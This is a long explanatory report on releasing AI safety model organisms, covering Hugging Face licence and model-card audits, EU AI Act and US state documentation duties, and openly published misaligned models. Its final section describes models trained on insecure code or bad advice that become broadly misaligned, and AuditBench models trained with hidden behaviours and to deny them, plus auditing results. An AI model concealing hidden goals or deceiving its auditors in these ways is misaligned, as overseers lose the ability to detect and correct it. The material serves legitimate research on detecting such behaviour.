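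The group can therefore publish the failure rates, the kinds of request that succeeded and a rough estimate of the effort involved, and keep the working prompts and harmful answers for researchers who apply for access. Without the answers, outsiders can't check how the grader labelled them. Publishing the requests helps, because other people can run them and grade the results themselves. It usually adds little risk, since most requests for harmful information contain very little of it.

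If the makers of a model organism release it at all, they should normally publish its trigger, because people who don't know the trigger can't avoid it. The exception is a model meant for blind tests, in which auditors try to discover the hidden behaviour. Its makers can put the trigger in a separate file and explain in the model card what the file contains and who shouldn't open it.

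## How accurate are the licence labels and model cards on published models?

Few published models have a card as detailed as the one the Boston group could write, and many have no licence label. Since 2025, several research teams have audited the labels and cards on Hugging Face. They mostly checked whether information was present, because verifying it takes far more work.

### Models without a licence label

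The software analyst firm RedMonk made the broadest count, scanning about 2.9 million models in May 2026 for *License Distribution on Hugging Face*. Almost 70% had no licence. Among the rest, Apache 2.0 was the most common, with about two and a half times as many models as MIT. More than two-thirds of the licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative.

If copyright protects weights, people who download an unlicensed model have no clear permission to copy or change it. But many unlicensed models are probably experiments that nobody else wants, and licences are much more common on models that people use. Erfan and colleagues found licences for 73% of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and Chae and colleagues found them for 85% of the 500 most-downloaded models.

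RedMonk warns that its scan cannot detect a wrong label. If someone fine-tunes a Llama model and labels the result Apache 2.0, which Meta's licence does not allow, the scan would count it as an Apache model. Models under a "modified MIT" licence, such as some versions of Kimi, usually appear under "other", but RedMonk could not guarantee that none of them carried the plain MIT label.

### Labels without the licence text

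A model can have the right label and still lack the text of the licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, an audit published by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues in February 2026, measured how often this happens. The same research group at Queen's University in Canada carried out the two audits of licence changes described below.

The group collected metadata for 1.9 million models in August 2025 and kept those that had at least one "like", declared their training data and were used by at least one application on GitHub. It then selected the cases in which the dataset, model and application were all labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, all permissive licences. A program compared the files in each repository with a library of known licence texts and counted a text as present if at least 90% of it matched.

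| | 1,015 datasets | 4,077 models | 16,408 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice naming an owner | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

In the audit, 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the text of the licence named on their label. Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset was among them. Large companies did no better than hobbyists. Only seven of the 462 audited models and datasets from 15 well-known organisations had both the licence text and a copyright notice, and none of Google's 116 models and datasets had the text.

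The likely reason is the design of the two sites. On GitHub a licence is normally a file, while on Hugging Face most publishers choose a licence in the model card's header and never add a licence file.

The group searched only files with likely names, such as `LICENSE` and `README`. To check what this missed, it scanned every file in 1,089 repositories. The filename search had missed all the licences in 2.2% of the model repositories and some of them in another 25%. The true figure for missing texts could therefore be somewhat lower than 95.8%, but these errors are too small to explain most of the gap.

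The last row of the table is a less reliable guide to compliance, because the group required a named copyright owner for every licence. Google's BERT model, for example, failed the test even though its repository contains the full Apache text. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who redistributes a work to keep its existing notices, but not to add new ones. Requiring a named owner makes more sense for MIT, whose text begins with the owner's name.

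Jewitt and colleagues also checked whether copyright notices were passed on from datasets to models and from models to applications. Of 58 links from a fully documented dataset to a model trained on it, 16 kept the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links from a fully documented model to an application, 121 (less than 6%) kept the model's notice.

The audit's conclusion that developers routinely break their obligations is too strong for the applications, which were found by searching for code that loads a model by name. Such code typically downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it, so the application's developer may never have distributed a copy that needed a notice. For the models, the conclusion depends on whether a dataset's terms apply to weights, which is disputed.

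### Does a missing text cancel the permission?

Jewitt and colleagues argue that a missing licence text makes the permission ambiguous. Default copyright could then apply, under which only the author may copy, change or share the work. They hedge this claim, noting that they are not lawyers. If they are right, almost every model with an MIT label is in practice unlicensed.

The label `license: mit` does not include the licence's terms, so a reader who sees only the label has to look elsewhere for the permission and its condition. The condition requires recipients to reproduce "the above copyright notice", which they cannot do if the publisher never wrote one.

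But the condition binds people who receive the software. A researcher who uploads her own model needs no permission from herself, so she cannot breach her own licence by leaving out a file. The court cases that the group cites, including *Jacobsen*, concern recipients. In another, the Paris Court of Appeal in 2024 ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay damages for breaking the GPL terms on Entr'Ouvert's software. Neither court had to consider an owner who named a licence and forgot to attach it.

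The label itself can also be evidence of permission. In the United States, an owner needs a signed document to transfer copyright or grant an exclusive licence, but can give non-exclusive permission orally or through conduct. UK law is similar. Choosing "MIT" from a list of licences is much clearer than most conduct, since the name refers to a well-known text that anyone can find in the SPDX catalogue. An owner who chose that label and then sued a user for copying would have a weak case.

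A recipient can repair the omission by adding the standard licence text and the publisher's name to any copies. A court is unlikely to penalise someone for leaving out a notice the owner never supplied. So the claim that all rights remain reserved is probably wrong when the owner uploaded the model and chose the label. This conclusion rests on general principles of copyright law, because the audit cites no ruling on this question.

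The missing text matters more when the publisher has fine-tuned someone else's model, as most safety researchers do. The Boston group, for example, would breach its base developer's Apache terms if it uploaded the merged weights with only the tag `license: apache-2.0`. Users would normally still have permission directly from the base developer, but they would have to find the missing notices themselves.

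A missing licence file also makes labelling mistakes harder to detect. If someone labels a model MIT when its real licence has an extra clause, readers would need the licence text to find the clause.

The MIT licence text excludes warranties and liability, so a researcher who never supplied it may also find it harder to argue that users accepted those exclusions. A safety group releasing a deliberately faulty model has good reason to include that text in the repository.

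### Licence changes between model and application

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, the Queen's University group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether applications had licences compatible with the models they used. They collected metadata for about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models. They also searched GitHub for Python code that loaded any of 9,112 popular models, and found 136,375 repositories.

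The group then looked up each pair of licences in a compatibility table, which flagged a conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 pairs (35.5%). This rate depends heavily on the table. On the same data, it was 3.2% with the European Commission's table and 1.1% with a table from an earlier study.

The large difference comes from licences written for AI models, such as RAILs and Meta's community licences. Traditional compatibility tables don't cover them, so the group wrote its own rules. Under these rules, using a model with an AI licence in an application with a permissive licence is a conflict. Such pairs made up 85% of all conflicts. If the table treated them as compatible, the conflict rate would fall to about 5%.

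The group was right to add rules, because a table that ignores RAILs cannot detect a breach of one. But a permissive licence on an application's own code does not relicense the model that the code loads. A developer can publish a chatbot interface under MIT and tell users to obtain the model on Meta's terms. A developer who includes the weights in the repository but leaves out the model's licence has probably breached that licence. The 35.5% includes both situations, so it is better to read it as the share of cases to check.

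### From dataset to application

*Don't Trust the Label*, a July 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, traced 232,270 chains, each from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application using that model. The audit sorted licences into categories such as permissive, share-alike and AI-specific, and checked whether the dataset's category also appeared on the application.

Permissive licences persisted from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while licences in every category with stronger obligations persisted in less than 7%. Share-alike licences, which include CC BY-SA, persisted in 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%). A permissive licence usually replaced the lost one.

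The 95.1% is weak evidence that developers respect upstream terms. In the 2025 audit, 91% of application licences were permissive, whatever the model's licence was. Most developers choose MIT or Apache out of habit, so the application at the end of the chain will usually match a permissive dataset by default. The group acknowledges that matches can occur by coincidence, for example when a model doesn't keep the dataset's licence category but the application happens to have it.

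Counting chains also gives popular datasets a lot of weight. Wikipedia begins 4,849 chains, probably almost a third of the share-alike total. Its low survival rate reflects many developers' decisions about one dataset, and most of those developers presumably believe that a model trained on an encyclopedia is not an adaptation of it.

In 62.3% of the chains, the dataset, the model or the application had no licence that the group could identify. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for almost 90% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset led to a licensed model. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs used to train image classifiers, was used in 243 models and, through them, 1,709 applications. If the publishers of a few such datasets stated their terms clearly, the licence labels on many models and applications that depend on them would be easier to judge.

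The 62.3% also includes some artefacts that have terms, because the group treated the label "other" as unknown, although publishers use it for custom licences. ImageNet's compilers, for instance, have long asked researchers to agree to use the pictures only for non-commercial research and education. A person can follow the link and read such terms, which an automated audit cannot interpret.

The group's main example of a label that gives too little information is the one on the sentence model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose mixed datasets are described earlier. The July audit found the model in 1,656 applications, and most of their developers probably read "Apache 2.0" and checked nothing else. The model's repository also lacked the full Apache text when the group checked it for the February audit.

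This example is available only because MiniLM's developers listed its datasets, which most publishers don't do. According to Jewitt and colleagues, 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 declared any training data in their metadata, and 29.6% declared a base model. The audits of chains leave out models without these declarations, so they would miss the same problems in a model with no dataset list.

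The 7.1% covers every model on the site, including quantized copies and abandoned experiments. Erfan and colleagues found dataset information for 39% of models with more than 100 downloads, so a safety group that fills in the `datasets` field would still be doing better than most publishers of popular models.

### What the model cards contain

Chae and colleagues found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models. They report that 376 of the 500 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. This count appears to come from a keyword search, which the study based on a list of risks from the US standards agency NIST.

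Several of the study's keywords are too general to show that a card discusses safety. The study counts any word beginning with "capabilit" as a reference to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks, so a card that mentions "multilingual capabilities" would be counted. It counts "availability" as information security, "synthetic" as obscene or abusive content, and any word beginning with "environment" as environmental impact, even in instructions for setting up a Python environment. Its totals of 288 models for information security and 256 for CBRN risks are therefore likely to be much too high.

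Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, examined the cards of 500 models that classify the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators compared each card with the 39 fields in Hugging Face's template and marked every field as complete, partial or missing, which produced about 78,000 judgements. The study used the majority judgement for each field.

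The annotators found far less information than the keyword search suggests. About 68% of the cards had no information about training data, 85% had none about the training procedure, and 96% had none about bias, risks and limitations. Only about 1% mentioned unsuitable uses. For 23% of the models, the annotators could not tell which output meant "positive" and which "negative", because the model returned unexplained labels such as "Label0".

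These were the most-downloaded sentiment models, but most of them had hardly any users. The top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads across all 1,207 sentiment models the researchers found, so the results describe obscure models better than popular ones.

Kadasi and colleagues also tried to check whether the performance scores on the cards were accurate. Almost none of the cards identified the test data, so the researchers ran the models on three other datasets of tweets, product reviews and financial news. About 88% of the models with a comparable published score did worse on these than their cards reported. The researchers concluded that about 88% of developers overstated their models' performance, but the test cannot support this, because a model can score lower on different data even if its published score is accurate.

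A model trained on film reviews will often do worse on financial news. The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 Reddit comments, and the average score fell from a reported 0.74 to 0.41 out of 1. However, the people who labelled those comments often disagreed about the right answer, which would lower any model's score. Both tests are evidence that published scores are a poor guide to performance on new material, but they don't show that the developers exaggerated.

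In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards for various types of model. They recorded whether each card covered eleven subjects in detail, merely mentioned them or left them out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation scores and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, though often superficially.

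They also counted 947 different section names in the cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, and the licence appeared under eight. A person can usually recognise that "Usage", "How to use" and "Quickstart" mean the same thing, but a program that looks for only one of these headings will report the section as missing from cards that use another.

Erfan and colleagues used a program to produce their bills of materials. The completeness scores averaged 54.31 out of 100, and the part of the score for model-card information averaged 19.51%.

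The overall score is hard to interpret because the tool gives every file 20 points for having the required structure, and more for details that the site supplies automatically, such as the model's name. The lowest score was 46.6, so a model with almost no documentation can score within eight points of the average.

Some of the missing points are also beyond a publisher's control. No file had an entry for compliance with standards or for the model's degree of autonomy, and only four of the 97,940 stated a subject domain. The tool probably cannot extract these fields, since it is unlikely that almost every publisher left them out. The tool also produced a meaningful description for only 211 models, although popular models almost always have a card that describes them.

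### Why the percentages differ

| Audit | Models | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | Keyword search | 75.2% have safety-specific fields |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models, most with few users | Four people read each card | 4% discuss bias, risks and limitations |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 models of various types | Coding by level of detail | About 65% cover safety evaluation |
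| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with more than 100 downloads | Automatic extraction | 19.51% average for model-card information |

The results probably differ mainly because the teams chose different models. Mamirov's team found a discussion of bias in about 60% of cards and Kadasi's team in 4%. Both counted partial information, so a difference in strictness is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Kadasi's team studied sentiment classifiers, which are often small student or hobby projects, while Mamirov's varied sample of 100 models is likely to include major releases with professional documentation.

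Kadasi's team found that models with fuller cards tended to rank higher for downloads, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.62, but Chae's team found no relationship between downloads and the number of governance keywords. Part of the reason is that all 500 models in Chae's sample were very popular, so the comparison left out the thousands of little-used models with empty cards. Within the top 500, the developer's habits seem to matter more than popularity, and Meta's and Google's cards contain many more safety terms than Alibaba's.

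The figures also depend on the method used to check the cards. Keyword searches overcount because they accept a word in any sense, while automatic extraction undercounts because it misses information in unexpected places. Human readers can avoid both errors, but they can judge only a few hundred cards and will sometimes disagree.

None of these audits sampled safety research models as a group. A typical model organism has few downloads, like most of Kadasi's models, but its makers have often explained it in detail in a paper, so its card may be short even when the information exists elsewhere. The existence of a paper does not justify a short card for a hazardous model.

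### Whether automatic card generation helps

Software can fill in model card details already recorded in a training program or repository. Hugging Face's training library can write a card that lists the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the software versions, but leaves "More information needed" under headings such as intended uses. The sentiment cards are consistent with the use of this kind of tool. About 41% gave at least some hyperparameters (the settings chosen for training), while 15% gave information on the training procedure and about 1% on unsuitable uses.

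A tool of this kind is worth using because it saves time and records details such as the learning rate without relying on anyone's memory. But it cannot supply the reasons a group trained a model, what the group withheld from the dataset, or which failures the group noticed and did not measure. This information is harder to document, and the model card will lack it unless the researchers add it themselves.

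Language models can write the missing paragraphs. Mamirov's team cites 2024 work by Liu and colleagues that showed it was feasible to generate whole model and data cards. The result will be useful if the language model summarises the researchers' own paper and the researchers check the summary. If it has only the weights' name and a configuration file, it will tend to produce plausible warnings that could apply to any model. Such a card might do well in a keyword search without containing any information about the model's behaviour.

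Language models can also grade model cards. Mamirov and colleagues built a system that searches the web for information about a model, has three language models rate the documentation on each subject, and takes the majority rating. It evaluated 50 models for less than $3. The paper reports no comparison with human ratings, so it is unclear how often the three models agree on the wrong answer. A low score could still help a research group find a section it left out.

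Automatic checks on licences are more promising, because labels are easier to compare than prose. A prototype released with the 2025 audit recommends compatible licences, and found at least one for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. It cannot correct a false label, and a developer may not want the licence it recommends. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of upstream datasets and models beside the publisher's choice and warn about conflicts. Such a warning could alert a researcher who is about to label a Llama derivative `apache-2.0`, before anyone downloads the model.

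## What documentation does the law require of an open-weight release?

The fields in Hugging Face's model card template are voluntary, so most researchers who leave them empty aren't breaking any law. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, including some developers who release the weights openly. California and New York have narrower laws aimed at the largest models.

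### The four duties in Article 53

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, sets out four duties:

- (a) Keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, its training and its test results, and give it on request to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) or to national authorities.
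- (b) Give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- (c) Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for authors who have opted out of text and data mining.
- (d) Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, left the four duties unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the law's main changes, such as later deadlines for high-risk AI systems.

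The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test, under which a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations (additions or multiplications) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that many operations.

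The test has exceptions in both directions. The Commission's examples include a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is too specialised to count. A safety classifier that only labels messages as harmful or acceptable would probably not count for the same reason, even if its makers built it from a large language model.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that disagrees with them should expect to have to defend its own interpretation.

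### What the open-source exemption removes

Providers are exempt from some of these duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models.

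| Duty | Other licences | Free and open-source licence | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
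| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption rests on the idea that openness already provides much of the transparency the Act is meant to ensure. The Commission accepts this for a model's design, but notes that an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. The two remaining duties therefore concern data.

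### Which licences qualify

The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. MIT and Apache 2.0 allow all of these. The Commission accepts share-alike terms, as well as requirements to credit the developer or keep notices.

It does not accept licences that limit use to non-commercial or research purposes, ban redistribution, set a threshold based on the number of users, or require users to buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses. A model under CC BY-NC therefore doesn't qualify. Neither do Llama 3.2 and Muse Spark Open, because of their commercial thresholds.

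Licences that forbid harmful uses are harder to classify. In one paragraph the Commission expects a licence to allow use without restrictions, except those on credit and redistribution. In a later one it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. A RAIL's ban on exploiting minors would probably pass, but its ban on some medical uses is more doubtful because many of those uses are legal and beneficial.

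This is more generous than the Open Source Definition, but a developer who uses a RAIL still has to justify each prohibition, unlike one who chooses MIT. Adding "for research use only" to the model card of an MIT-licensed model can create the same problem, since a regulator might read the phrase as a condition.

A developer can also lose the exemption without changing the licence. The Commission allows developers to verify users of a gated release for safety or security, as long as the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But it treats compulsory collection of personal data as a form of payment unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security. A group that requires names and email addresses and then uses them to advertise its courses would risk the exemption, though offering optional paid support is acceptable.

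The developer must also publish enough information for others to use the model, including at least its input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and technical instructions for building it into a system. A general-purpose model uploaded with an MIT label and an empty model card would therefore probably not qualify for the documentation exemption.

### The summary of training content

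Exempt providers still have to publish the training summary. Its purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, is to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Commission published the template in July 2025 with an explanatory notice. It has three parts:

1. General information, including the provider, the model, the types of data (such as text or images) and their approximate size.
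2. The sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, users' data and synthetic data.
3. How the provider handled the data, including what it did to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

Providers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for that type of content, and can describe the rest in general terms. Pinsent Masons notes that providers must also list the websites from which they scraped the most data. Most companies must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, while smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

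These limits keep the work manageable, but they make the summary less useful to the people it is meant to help. A novelist whose small website is not in the top 10% will not find it on the list. The AI Act allows this trade-off because it requires a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets.

The template is also less useful to another research team than the table in the Boston group's model card, because it doesn't require the exact version of each dataset, the proportions in the training mix or the details of every filter. A safety group that has to publish the summary should also publish a fuller table.

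Small organisations can complete the template. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that Hugging Face had already published detailed summaries, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their data.

### The model documentation form

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers duties (a) and (b). The form asks about:

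- the provider, the model's version and its release date
- its architecture, number of parameters, and input and output types
- how the provider distributes it, and under which licence
- intended uses, the acceptable use policy, and the hardware and software needed
- the training process and the reasons for the main design choices
- the type, origin and selection of the training, testing and validation data
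- computing power and energy used

The form marks whether each answer is for companies building on the model, the AI Office or national authorities. For example, authorities can ask for the number of parameters to two significant figures, while those companies may receive only a range. Signatories keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

An exempt open-source provider doesn't have to complete the form, but the form is a good checklist for facts that are easy to lose, such as the computing power used. It is a poor substitute for a model card because most of the answers never become public, and it has little space to describe problems that arise when people use the model. A provider that doesn't sign the code must show in another way how it complies. The Commission suggests that the provider compare its measures with the code's, and warns that companies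 that don't sign may receive more requests for information.

### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

Most safety researchers start from somebody else's model, so they need to know whether Article 53 applies to them or only to the base developer. The Commission regards someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

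Suppose the base model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the line is 10²⁴. The Commission credits an H100, a processor widely used for AI, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. A two-hour fine-tuning run on one H100 therefore uses at most:

989 × 10¹² × 7,200 seconds ≈ 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations

The group would have to repeat that run about 140,000 times to reach 10²⁴, which would take the processor 32 years at full speed.

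If the base developer has not published a figure for computing power, a researcher can estimate it for many large language models by multiplying parameters by training tokens and then by six. If the Boston group's base has 7 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total is about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²³. The group's supervised stage used 63,000 examples. At 500 tokens each, the same formula gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is again more than 100,000 times too small.

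If a researcher doesn't know how much compute trained the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. A well-funded laboratory could cross the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² operations, in about eight days with a hundred H100s running at half their peak speed. A group that continues a model's original training on billions of new documents should therefore record its processor hours.

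A group whose modification crosses the threshold has to document only that modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. However, if the base model is classified as having systemic risk, the modified model is too, and the group takes on the full set of safety duties.

Computing power is a reasonable measure of new capabilities but a poor measure of lost safeguards. A small group could remove many of a model's refusals in an afternoon. If the base model has systemic risk, that change might significantly alter the risk while using a tiny fraction of the original computing power. The group could then be a provider under the Commission's general principle, but it would not be one under the one-third test.

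The European Commission's *General FAQ* points towards the second answer. It says fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third test as the criterion. The guidelines call the same test indicative, so the Commission could decide otherwise. They also say that few modifications currently meet the test and that it is mainly meant for larger ones in future. Researchers who remove safeguards from one of the most advanced open-weight models can't be certain that a short training run keeps them outside the rules.

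### Research models

The Act also does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide for developers on Hugging Face, describes the exemptions for research models as full or partial.

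Publishing the weights makes the legal position less certain. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as a way of placing it on the market, and this can apply even if the model is free. However, the Act requires the supply to be "in the course of a commercial activity". A university that uploads a model with its paper has a good argument that its activity isn't commercial, but that argument is weaker for a company that releases a research model to attract customers.

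The "solely for research" exclusion probably depends on why the group made the model, with the model card and paper as evidence of that purpose. The MIT licence complicates this because it allows anyone to use the model commercially, and a critic could say that a developer who chooses it has more than research in mind. No court has settled the question.

The Commission's drafting history helps academic groups a little. After its public consultation, the Commission changed the proposed threshold because several models below 10²³ operations were research projects by non-commercial groups, and it thought these unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This reasoning does not exempt every academic model above the threshold.

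The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, including a group in Boston. A developer can avoid coverage by clearly excluding EU distribution and use, but the MIT licence lets recipients use the model anywhere.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, test models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A recall would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

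The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One dealt with safety and security and went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The AI Office asked these companies for the summaries and an account of how they complied with copyright law.

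These requests come before any formal investigation, so they don't establish that the companies broke the law. They do show that the AI Office is checking the training summary, which open-source providers must also provide. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, found the earlier supervision very cooperative. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he concludes that the AI Office now expects companies to have worked out whether their models are general-purpose and to have drafted their documents.

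A research group that thinks it is outside Article 53 should therefore write down why. A page recording the estimated computing power used to train the base model, the group's own processor hours and the purpose of the release would cover most of the questions a regulator is likely to ask.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Chae and colleagues compare this threshold with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk. The base model in the example above was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a thirtieth of California's threshold.

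Developers above the law's threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The report gives a contact method, the release date, the model's languages and output types, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Those developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. The law has no general exemption for open weights.

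New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 identified large developers by a $100 million threshold for spending on computing power. Amendments in early 2026 brought the law closer to California's, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and, for the main duties, $500 million in revenue. Those duties include publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents to the state.

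Few safety research groups come close to meeting either test. The Boston group's fine-tuning used about 10¹⁸ operations, and university laboratories do not train models with 10²⁶. The revenue test also exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, even if they trained a model of that size.

The law is less clear about fine-tuning a base model that was itself trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's definition counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This most naturally describes a company that keeps improving its own model, but a strict reader could add the base developer's computing power to the fine-tuner's total. Until a court or the state clarifies this, a small group that builds on such a model can protect itself with little extra work by publishing the basic transparency report, because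 a good model card already contains almost everything in it.

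## Should models trained to misbehave be released openly?

The EU's AI Act and the American state laws rarely apply to small groups that make model organisms, so these groups mostly decide for themselves whether to release them. Several groups have released model organisms since 2025, on different terms and with very different amounts of explanation.

### What researchers have published

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They had trained one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models on insecure code, and uploaded all 32.8 billion weights. The three-sentence model card, *Qwen Coder Insecure*, identifies the paper, the base model and the dataset, and warns that the model is "not suited for production workloads". A developer could take this to mean that the model is slow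 or unfinished, and only the paper's title strongly hints at anything worse.

In 2025 the repository for Emergent Misalignment's *Qwen-Coder-Insecure* had no licence label, because the model card's metadata was empty, and its file list shows no `LICENSE` file. The base model's Apache 2.0 licence requires anyone who redistributes the model to include a copy of the licence. Featherless, a commercial hosting company, still lists the model for customers to run (*Qwen-Coder-Insecure*, 2025).

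Turner, Soligo and colleagues followed in mid-2025 with models that show the same effect after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Their Hugging Face page, Model Organisms for EM, lists 38 models, including adapters and steering vectors for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its answers in a particular direction. The page has no datasets. The group password-protects its training data to deter scraping (automated collection from the web), as the Hugging Face user cds-jb explains in *em bad medical narrow*.

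*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection designed for other people to use. It contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from invented documents that described it. Each model then received one of two further kinds of training to stop it admitting the behaviour when asked, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Every model plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4.

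Sheshadri and colleagues also released Qwen 3 14B versions, the training data and the code for making and testing the models. The models appear to be in the Hugging Face account auditing-agents. One of its Llama repositories, *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*, contains a 3.3 GB adapter, while the full model would be roughly 140 GB at two bytes per weight. To use the adapter, a researcher has to get the base weights on Meta's terms. The Qwen adapters are simpler in this respect because Qwen 3 is under Apache 2.0.

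### The case for release

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained its own version of Betley and colleagues' model on code vulnerabilities and gave it the same name, Qwen-Coder-Insecure. According to the model card, EleutherAI's version does not give misaligned answers to the original test questions, "for reasons we don't currently understand". Because both sets of weights are public, anyone can put the same questions to both models and look for the difference. If Betley and colleagues had published only a paper, other people would have had no original model to compare with the failed replication.

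Open organisms also give researchers a shared test. A team that invents a way of finding hidden behaviour usually first tries it on a model it made itself, and may unconsciously have made the behaviour easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator various tools and counted how often one of its ten guesses identified the hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and 58.0% using the best tool, which made the model continue many varied pieces of raw text. With a tool meant to make the model more honest, it succeeded in only 22.3%.

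The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents but helped much less on models trained on conversations.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used the collection in this way. They theorised that a model with a hidden behaviour would learn an obvious version of it more easily than a normal model would, even if they trained only a small part of its weights. This held for five organisms of their own. They could also tell seven of AuditBench's Qwen organisms from the unmodified base model, most clearly when they trained 10–20% of an adapter's parameters.

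The outside test makes their claim more credible, although they chose the seven models partly because those models showed their behaviour clearly. They also warn that they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Another 2026 paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, tests two more methods on AuditBench.

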